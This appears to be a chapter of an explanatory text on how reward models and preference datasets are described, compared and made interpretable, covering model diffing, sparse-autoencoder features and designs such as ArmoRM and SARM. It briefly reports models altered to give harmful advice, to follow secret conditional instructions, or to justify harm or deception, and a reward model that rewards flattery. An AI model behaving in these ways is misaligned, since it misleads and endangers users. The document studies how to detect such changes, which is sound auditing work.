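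## How is a pattern of disagreement put into words?

Rewriting a response can show whether warmth affects a reward model's score, but someone first has to suspect that warmth matters. When two models disagree on thousands of pairs, there are too many for anyone to read in search of a pattern. Researchers therefore use programs to generate short general statements, such as "A favours refusals more than B", and test them on the data.

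A good statement predicts what the models will do on cases beyond those used to write it. It also needs the right level of detail. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives "Model A produces better responses" as an example that is too vague to act on, and "Model A uses '|' more often" as one that is too narrow to explain much. Some statements are accurate and specific but not worth knowing, because they describe a trivial habit or something everyone expected.

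### Compressing labels into principles

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from existing judgements and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

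Their program shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and prompts it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for one of the responses or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs or don't help to reproduce the labels, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. Without the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset the researchers tried.

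The ranking rule favours broad principles. A principle that applies to 1,000 pairs and is right on 55 percent of them scores 550 − 450 = 100. One that applies to 100 pairs and is right on 95 percent scores only 95 − 5 = 90, though it is much more informative about those pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels without a constitution, which left little room for improvement. So they also reversed every label, wrote a constitution from 65 of the reversed pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66 percent of the reversed labels with the constitution and 27 percent without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the score depends on both the principles and the model that applies them.

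Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by keeping the principles fixed and comparing a language model that judged by the whole list with a simple majority vote. The two methods agreed on only 73 percent of pairs. The votes agreed 73 percent of the time between different models and 81 percent within one model. A plain list doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict, so models A and B from the short-story example could share the same list.

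One way around this is to use only the pairs on which two reward models disagree, with A's choice as the label. Each surviving principle then describes something A favours and B doesn't, at least on those pairs. Findeis and colleagues did something similar with two groups of people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on controversial topics. One group, born in the same region, was known to rank Mistral-7b unusually highly, and the other was known to dislike Llama-2-7b. The constitutions suggested that the first group wanted concise answers, while the second often wanted more detail. With only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, the researchers had too few for a held-out test, so the constitutions explain these pairs but haven't been shown to predict choices on new ones.

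A single pair is also a poor basis for a general principle, because its two responses differ in many ways. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) instead proposes principles from several pairs at once. It first represents each pair by the difference between the embeddings of its two responses, then groups pairs with similar differences.

### Finding the differences before looking at the labels

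Movva and colleagues also start from embedding differences, but they use their 32-feature sparse autoencoder to find the recurring ones. A feature for jokes, for example, would be positive if the first response has more jokes, negative if the second does, and zero if neither has notably more. This step doesn't use the labels.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses on which the feature is especially strong and describes how the responses differ. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then takes each description and decides, for each of 300 other pairs, which response fits the description better, if either does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

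On average, 19.6 of the 32 features survived. When the researchers instead used the 32 most variable numbers in the embedding, 12.7 survived, and when they used principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only 4.9 did. So the autoencoder makes the differences easier to name. But the average fidelity was only 0.33, and a description with that correlation accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues treat the names as starting points and advise people to read examples with a range of feature values.

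The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(first preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ is the curve from the Bradley-Terry model, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β shows how the feature relates to the choice between responses of equal length. Without the length term, features that mostly track length would look important. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is where figures such as LMArena's 31-point penalty for refusals come from.

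The same regression could compare two reward models if we replaced the label with the gap between their margins. For A and B, a linear regression of that gap on the two qualities would give +1 for candour and −1 for warmth. We could put this into words as "Compared with B, A gives more weight to candour and less to warmth".

### What a dataset can measure and what its labels express

Movva and colleagues call the ways in which paired responses differ a dataset's *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict which response people chose its *expressed preferences*. If both responses to every prompt are equally frank, we can't learn from the labels whether people prefer frank responses.

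The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the responses they collected vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and often differ in whether they engage with a question about abortion or religion at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses that reflected diverse values, and these differ more in substance, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. A developer can check for such variation before paying for any labels. The same check is useful before comparing two reward models, because finding no difference in how they treat refusals means little if few of the responses are refusals.

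Some expressed preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, were common to all the datasets. Most were specific to one dataset, and some conflicted. To compare the datasets, each of which has its own autoencoder, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. People on Reddit liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

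The conflict over refusals is less direct because two autoencoders learned the features separately. LMArena's feature covers refusals in general, while HH-RLHF's covers complying with violent or illegal requests. Still, in the LMArena pairs with the highest feature values, the researchers found that one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. They also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn from contradictory labels.

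### How well the features predict choices

To see how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They measured AUC, the chance that a predictor gives the first response a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
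|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 67 percent is the mean of the five percentages above it. Dividing the average gain of the features (0.172) by that of the reward model (0.266) gives 65 percent, so the choice of average makes little difference. The variation between datasets matters more, since a short list of features describes nearly all of the predictable preference in LMArena but less than a third of it in HH-RLHF.

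Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response, and the autoencoder never saw these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the pair's four most active features. The explanation matched in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four random inactive features. The features clearly capture something that annotators notice, but the one-in-three match rate for random features suggests that the standard for a match was loose.

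People's explanations are an imperfect standard anyway. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. The ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Even a correct statement may predict little. Length, relevance and coherence still counted in a response's favour later in the conversations, and refusal language still counted against it. Yet weights fitted to the first ratings predicted only 54.8 percent of later choices between two responses from the same model.

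Movva and colleagues also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking the top ten statements from each method on each of five datasets. Controlling for length and the method's other statements, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. With both methods in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. This test favours specific statements, because broad principles overlap and explain the same choices. But the principles also missed some large effects, including LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses. They tended to be general, like "directly answers the user's question with specifics", as we would expect from a ranking that favours wide coverage. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the principles did better in the joint regression (8 against 4), so the two methods may complement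 each other.

### Acting on a description

Researchers can use such a description to find the labels behind an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe response in only 8.9 percent of the safety cases in RewardBench 2, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model trained after 1,000 swaps picked it in 46.2 percent, with no significant loss on the other subjects. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the labels and the trained model's behaviour changed with them. The experiment shows how those labels affect a reward model, but not why people chose as they did.

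The swaps also change LMArena's ranking of chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The ranking therefore depends partly on how voters feel about refusals.

Descriptions can also help a developer decide which differences between people to accommodate. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so the researchers could estimate how much a feature's effect varies between annotators. The most divisive feature was the use of prose instead of bulleted lists. Most people disliked prose, but an estimated 18 percent preferred it. Adjusting only this feature for each person, using 16 of their conversations, raised AUC on their other conversations by about 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but this adjustment does not adapt the model to each person's political preferences. A conventional personalised reward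 model might predict better, but it would not show which preferences it had adapted to.

### Describing how two chat models differ

The methods so far explain labels, but model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models, usually starts from the models themselves. Some versions compare internal representations, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does for models with different architectures. Kempf and colleagues study versions that need only the models' responses and therefore also work on closed models. Reward models don't write responses, but A and B could each score the same 16 candidate responses to each prompt. The same methods could then describe how A's top-scoring responses differ from B's.

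Kempf and colleagues compared two methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. A program then removes the models' names, clusters similar differences and has a language model summarise each cluster. For each cluster, it checks which model showed the behaviour more often and discards the cluster if neither model accounts for at least 65 percent of the cases.

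The other method runs all the responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder trained on that model's internal activations shows which features are active in each response. The program picks the features that appear much more often in one model's responses than in the other's, and uses a language model to turn them into statements. This autoencoder's features were already learned in general training, whereas Movva and colleagues' autoencoder learns its few features from the dataset being studied.

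To evaluate the statements, a language model read responses to 500 new prompts without knowing which model the statement referred to. It decided which response showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which it picked one of the responses, and *accuracy* is the share of those picks that matched the statement. An earlier measure combined the two into

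frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1),

which is the same as correct minus incorrect votes, divided by the number of prompts. Kempf and colleagues keep the parts separate because a behaviour that appears on 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model gets the same score, 0.1, as one that appears on every prompt and is right only 55 percent of the time. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each statement was, from 1 to 5.

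One test used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. This training also makes the model give harmful advice on other subjects.

| Statement about the retrained model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Gives much shorter responses | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
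| Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often as an overly simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |

The perfect accuracy in the first row comes from only 17 prompts. The ratings of interest also look unreliable, since the first and third statements describe much the same problem.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's statements were more abstract. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Both were right, as the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Subtle differences between real versions are harder to describe than ones researchers have trained in. Average accuracy was much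 lower for the Gemini pair than for the retrained models, at 63 percent for the language-model method and 72 percent for the autoencoder.

Both methods missed the trained behavior in a version of Gemma 2 9B that was trained to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that its responses were shorter and more repetitive, which were real side effects of the training. Both methods rely on reading responses, and these responses contained little sign of the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear, and even on those, fewer than 7 percent of responses showed it, with no significant difference between the retrained model and the original.

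### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare difference. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind instead built agents that write their own prompts for two models, compare the responses and follow up on anything suspicious. Each agent has ten turns and can request up to five responses from each model at a time. The team instructs each agent to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ, and to state what the difference is and when it occurs.

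The team ran 50 agents on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had another model choose the most interesting findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. This comes close to a value difference, since it concerns when to offer unrequested help. Gemini 3 Flash also kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne". These findings held up in spot checks, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the differences, because the agents chose their prompts to expose them.

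The team also gave models secret instructions that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words. One agent reported that the model replied in French to prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is almost exactly right. But the agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. This is a weakness when comparing values, because "A refuses more than B" and "A refuses more than B when the user mentions a weapon" can call for different decisions. For subtle behaviours, agents that compared two models nearly always did better than agents that studied only one. They rarely reported a difference between identical models, but they too missed Gemma's assumption about the user's gender.

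Each agent both proposes and checks its own hypothesis. The team expects that giving these jobs to separate agents would reduce false reports.

### Testing statements blind

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a hypothesis from testing it. The researchers group prompts on similar subjects, and a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from a group and writes one hypothesis about how the two models being compared differ. A second language model then reads new responses one at a time, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the hypothesis's description of one model or the other. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance. Because the researchers test many hypotheses at once, they apply a correction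 that keeps the expected share of false positives among those that pass to about 5 percent. Generating and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents.

They then applied the method to three models that other methods had altered. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | Statements about personality and views (135 hypotheses) | Text completions about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
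|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero result is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't always report a difference. The fact-edited model's answers to yes-or-no questions about personality had hardly changed, but the method found differences in its longer answers. These drifted towards politics in Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edits involved Albania's capital, and described entertainers as political figures. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

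A hypothesis can pass the test even if the difference it describes is small. For the Harry Potter model, the hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of just 0.59 on text completions. Hypotheses that combine several clues also have an advantage, since any of the clues may help to identify the model. One hypothesis about the reasoning model covers step-by-step analysis, ethical limits, transparency and trust. Pope and colleagues have a language model break such statements into themes, which are easier to read, but they don't test the themes separately. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model values transparency more, since other parts of the hypothesis may be why it passed.

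### Why an accurate description may miss the cause

Pope and colleagues also tested their method on differences they had created. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using prompts on other subjects. In each of the 144 runs, at least one hypothesis named the persona. Nearly every group of prompts produced a hypothesis that passed the blind test, but only 65 percent produced one that named the persona. The remaining hypotheses usually described a related but less specific trait. They could still be used to tell the models apart, with an average AUC of 0.90 on the subject they came from, but they didn't identify what the researchers had changed.

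The same can happen with a reward model. Suppose a model rewards only candour, and frank replies tend to be short, so that candour and brevity have a correlation of 0.8 across pairs. If the list of features includes brevity but not candour, the regression will attribute the preference to brevity. Under the same bell curves as in the earlier examples, the description "This model prefers short replies" would correctly predict about 80 percent of new pairs, even though length has no effect on the score. More pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake, but pairs in which the franker reply is longer would. For this reason, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* trains reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated to different degrees, then tests them on pairs where the two conflict.

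Movva and colleagues found that responses in Community Alignment that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. When the researchers read the pairs, they saw that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked, so the annotators were probably rejecting a digression. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre.

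Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn from a feature whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. A correlation can therefore matter to a developer even when it misrepresents people's reasons. For example, a reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

With a reward model, a researcher can test the cause by rewriting responses, as He and colleagues do. *UNMASK* (2026) treats discovery and causal testing as separate stages. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, it found that apologetic refusals very strongly predicted which response was labelled as chosen, with an odds ratio of 161. To find out whether a particular reward model relies on that clue, the researchers would have to run the model on altered responses.

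Human labels are harder to test this way because the annotators would have to come back and judge the rewritten responses. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that none shows what the annotators were thinking. They are particularly concerned about descriptions of demographic groups, since someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice.

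## Can a reward model be built so that its values can be read?

A description of a reward model written after training can predict the model's choices without identifying what causes them. We could instead build a reward model that scores each response on named preference dimensions and computes the reward from those scores alone. We could then read its priorities from the formula instead of inferring them from its choices.

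### Subtracting one model's weights from the other's

This would make comparison very easy for two reward models that use the same dimensions and combine them in a weighted sum. If d lists the differences between two responses on these dimensions, and w_A and w_B are the models' weights, then

A's margin − B's margin = (w_A − w_B) · d.

In the short-story example, the entire value difference between the two models is w_A − w_B = (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). Movva and colleagues estimate similar weights from human labels, but here the weights are part of the model.

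Correlated dimensions make the weights less informative. Suppose frank replies are usually also warm, so that frankness and warmth have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs. Under the same bell curves as before, A and B disagree on only about 5 percent of pairs, compared with 20 percent when the two qualities are independent. Weights of 2 and 1 then fit the training data almost as well as weights of 1 and 2, so two training runs could easily end up with different ones. Someone reading the weights would see a large difference in values that hardly affects the models' choices, at least until a chat model starts to write replies that are frank and cold.

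A wrong name can be worse. Suppose a Model D gives every response the same score as A, but the dimension its developers call "candour" actually measures candour plus warmth. D's weights are then 2 and −1, because

2 × (candour + warmth) − warmth = 2 × candour + warmth.

A reader would conclude that D dislikes warmth, although A and D agree on every pair.

### Separate scores and a mixing rule

Later designs build on ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They froze an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a single linear layer on top of it to predict 19 ratings, from helpfulness and honesty to the readability of code. The nearly 600,000 rated examples came from eight datasets. Most examples have only a few of the 19 ratings, so the training ignores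 the missing ones.

Two of the 19 ratings are called helpfulness. People in the United States gave one and GPT-4 gave the other, using different instructions, so the researchers kept them separate. Two reward models that each have a "helpfulness" score may also measure different things.

A small second network reads the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It learns from pairs in ten preference datasets. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when it asks for help with math. ArmoRM's priorities therefore vary with the prompt, and so does the difference between the weights of two such models. But the weights are fixed for any one prompt, so the margin between two responses is exactly the sum of 19 contributions.

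The mixing weights don't show everything, though. Most of the ratings rise with the length of a response, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

adjusted rating i = rating i − λᵢ × verbosity.

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the adjusted rating has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. Suppose the network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and honesty a weight of 0.4, and the λs for these two ratings are 0.5 and 0.25. The score then includes the verbosity rating multiplied by −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.4. Someone who read only the mixing weights would miss this penalty.

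ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat prompts, while accuracy on easy chat prompts fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Overall accuracy therefore didn't fall with ArmoRM's design, but the model also learned from additional data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Do the labels fit?

A 2026 forum post reported an audit of ArmoRM's 19 rating outputs, or heads. The auditor counted a head as valid if it scored the human-preferred response above the rejected one in at least 65 percent of pairs, with a clear and statistically significant gap. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on ordinary pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of five attributes.

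This is only one forum study, and its standard was stricter than "better than chance". Three other heads scored between 57 and 61 percent on HH-RLHF, too high to be luck with 800 pairs. A head can also fail this test while measuring exactly what its label says. For example, the verbosity head scored the human choice higher in only 39 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs, but people may have preferred shorter answers there.

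The audit includes heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is on the list of objectives that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published. Its results for individual heads, such as 52 percent for "safety" on HH-RLHF, may therefore be for objectives other than the ones named. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 don't depend on the names.

A more direct test used HelpSteer2 pairs in which one attribute differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale and the others by at most 1. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response in 95 percent of 200 such pairs, and the complexity head the more complex one in 86 percent of 35. These two labels seem to fit. The helpfulness head managed only 67 percent on its own pairs, and four heads with other names did slightly better, at 71 to 72 percent. The differences are small enough to be noise, but many of the heads clearly overlap.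 Across 1,600 responses, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, which is even higher than in the example with A and B. (ArmoRM learned these five attributes from the first HelpSteer dataset, so this is a favourable test.)

Ordinary reward models have no labelled heads, but researchers can test whether their internal states contain the same information. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced MRMBench to do this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "harmful" or "harmless" from the model's final internal state. The six probes cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

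The best 8-billion-parameter reward model in their main results averaged 79.6 percent on the easier version of the test, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model not trained to give rewards, reached 75.2 percent. Most of what the probes detect therefore comes from general language training. Some differences are still informative. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model and the smaller RM-Gemma-2B scored 71.1 and 71.7 percent on helpfulness, but 90.9 and 54.5 percent on harmlessness. No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. On complexity, five different models scored exactly 90.9 percent, which suggests that the probe may just have been predicting the most common label.

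A probe can succeed even if the reward doesn't depend on the information it finds. A model's internal state could distinguish warm replies from cold ones perfectly while the final layer gave warmth a weight of zero. Wang, Huo and colleagues also measure how close a response's internal state is to typical examples on each dimension. They interpret a small distance as reliance on that dimension, but the distance only measures similarity. A large distance may still be a useful warning sign. When they trained a chat model and discarded responses that were far from all the typical examples, the model won 62.5 percent of comparisons with its starting point, versus about 57 percent with ordinary training.

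### Decision trees over attribute differences

A weighted sum lets a large enough advantage in warmth make up for any lack of candour. A decision tree can express priorities that don't allow this, such as "choose the franker reply, and consider warmth only if the replies are about equally frank". It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the differences between two responses, and each path through the tests ends in a probability that the first response is preferred.

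Li fitted decision trees to the choices of people and several dozen chat models on up to 2,448 pairs from HelpSteer2. At each step, the procedure picks the attribute and threshold that best predict the choices. Li stopped after three levels, so each tree can give at most eight different probabilities. The trees for human annotators and GPT-4o both split on helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, while the tree for Llama 3.1 8B split on verbosity first.

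The contrast is easy to read but less informative than it looks. Helpfulness here is a human rating of the response's overall helpfulness, so a tree that starts with it mostly shows that the model prefers responses people consider good. When two attributes are strongly correlated, a small change in the data can also change which one comes first. Li therefore refitted each tree 100 times and averaged the importance of each attribute. Models that agreed less with people still relied more on verbosity. Many of the models were also inconsistent. Li showed every pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where the model made the same choice both times. For 13 of the 34 models, that was fewer than half of the pairs.

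Li built a reward model from a tree by retraining the last layer of a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings, then fitting a tree to the differences between the predicted ratings. The 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 94.3 to 95.4, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter version rose from 93.1 to 94.5. As with ArmoRM, there is no sign that the change reduced accuracy, although the new models also had additional training data.

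A tree over differences has one awkward property. Suppose the rule is to choose the franker reply if the difference in candour is more than 1 unit, and otherwise the warmer one. Take three replies:

| Reply | Candour | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 0 |

The rule prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each of those pairs differs by only 1 unit of candour, but it prefers Z to X. No single score for each reply can reproduce these choices. The trees also have no weights to subtract, so comparing two trees means comparing their rules.

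*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) avoids circular preferences by using a decision tree to score what an agent does instead of comparing two options. The researchers trained the trees directly on people's preferences between sequences of behaviour, including some recorded as images. Agents trained with these trees often performed about as well as those trained with a larger neural network. Reading a tree could also show that it rewarded the wrong thing before anyone trained an agent on it.

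### Sparse features as the basis of the score

ArmoRM and Li's trees need people or models to rate each attribute, so they can only use attributes that someone thought to rate. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without ratings. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put one inside a reward model and call the result SARM.

They first train the autoencoder on the internal states in a middle layer of Llama 3, using only the state at the end of each sentence, where the model is more likely to represent the meaning of the whole sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at a time. They then remove all the later layers and compute the reward as

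reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights come from ordinary Bradley-Terry training on about 80,000 preference pairs. Finally, GPT-4o names the features from passages that activate them.

Feature 58353, "Calculations and programming", has a weight of +0.00080, and feature 17289, "Harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.00088. A reader can also change the weights. When the researchers multiplied one safety feature's weight by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while the scores of other responses barely changed.

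SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model of nearly twice the size and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting values, the score fell to 68.4, so the features contribute to accuracy. They did not compare SARM with the same shortened network with an ordinary final layer, which would best measure how much accuracy is lost by making the model readable.

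The features' names are less reliable than the arithmetic. Feature 60427 has a positive weight and is named "Ethical considerations", but one of the three published passages that activate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Rewarding polite closings would be a different value from rewarding ethics. The researchers acknowledge that the features may not match human concepts.

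Subtracting the weights of two SARMs may also be uninformative, even if both started with the same autoencoder. The autoencoder stays fixed during reward training, but the layers below it change. Feature 58353 could therefore respond to different text in the two models, and a difference in its weight would then have no clear meaning.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) doesn't have this problem because it leaves the whole language model unchanged. It uses a public autoencoder to find the 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal state. SparseRM measures how far a response's state extends along each of the 256 directions and passes these numbers to a small neural network trained on only about 1,000 pairs. In the version for truthfulness,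 the chosen features include "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks".

The table shows the accuracy with different inputs to the small network.

| Input | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
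| Feature strengths from the autoencoder | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Using the selected directions lowers accuracy very little. But random directions, which have no names, are only 1.4 to 2.9 points worse, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on the directions being meaningful. The feature names actually describe the feature strengths, which on average do about as well as random directions (90.7 and 90.6 percent). The small network can also combine its inputs in complicated ways, so the reward for "Joking" has no single weight and may depend on the other 255 numbers.

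### Finding features in a finished model

Many existing reward models were not designed to be readable. In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* described an attempt to explain one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained an autoencoder with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. Using the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins, they picked the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most according to a fast approximation, then removed these one at a time to measure their real effect.

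The reward model's features have causal effects on the reward. In one response, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses. Some features raised the reward instead. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer increased its reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake, and removing the matching features undid part of the increase.

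But the features rarely accounted for the whole difference. Even after the five strongest features for web addresses were removed, responses with fake addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Several features for repeated text explained much, but not all, of the penalty for repetition. Features for famous names and films seemed important in the data, but the researchers couldn't use them to write prompts that changed the reward as expected. The autoencoders for later layers, which are closest to the final score, also worked badly.

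One reader of the post asked whether the method beats reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and testing the guess with an edit. The reply was that features can expose accidental changes, such as an edit for length that also removes the final full stop. Another reader counted web addresses in HH-RLHF and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected response had one, against 199 in which only the preferred response did. This imbalance is an obvious source of the model's penalty on web addresses, but the model would often be wrong if it judged responses by web addresses alone. The test prompts were short and artificial, so the model may use subtler cues on ordinary responses.

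### A short text about each rater

The dimensions can also be plain sentences. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a language model reads some of one person's ratings and writes a short profile of that person's values. A decoder model then uses the profile to predict how the person would rate other things. For someone with Model A's values, a profile might read "Wants honest criticism even when it hurts, but appreciates kindness that doesn't make the criticism less honest".

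The profiles kept at least 70 percent of the useful information about a rater that the example ratings contained, and held more of it than demographic details did. Putting the information in readable form therefore lost up to 30 percent of it, a clearer measure of the loss than is available for any of the reward models above. Grouping people by their profiles also explained their ratings better than grouping them by the most predictive demographics.

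A reader can edit a profile and see how the predictions change. However, the researchers have not yet asked people whether they feel well represented by their profiles. The decoder also has to interpret the text, and the researchers leave open how it handles a profile with conflicting values. Clifford and colleagues found that different models often apply the same list of principles differently, so the same profile could lead to different predictions from different decoders.

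### Which part of the computation is readable?

ArmoRM, Li's reward models and SARM all compute their final preference only from quantities that a reader can see. In this sense their last step is readable, whether or not the quantities are named correctly. But a reader can learn little from that step about how the model arrives at those quantities.

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and a reward model's final layer takes a weighted sum of that total. The reward of a 32-layer model therefore splits exactly into contributions from 64 components. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these contributions with the effect of replacing a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, and found that the two measures can differ greatly. For a helpfulness pair in a Skywork reward model, the largest contribution, 5.60, came from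 the last layer, where the replacement had almost no effect. Replacing a component's output in the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

The rank correlation between contribution and effect, averaged over three pairs per model, was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. This is a very small sample, and some mismatch is expected because every later layer depends on the first. Still, an exact sum at the end clearly does not show which earlier parts matter. For SARM, this means we can know exactly how much "Ethical considerations" added to a score without knowing why the feature was active.

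| Design | What determines the preference | How to compare two models |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 ratings, with weights that depend on the prompt | Subtract weights for each prompt, if the ratings mean the same |
| Decision tree | Five predicted ratings and a few thresholds | Compare the rules |
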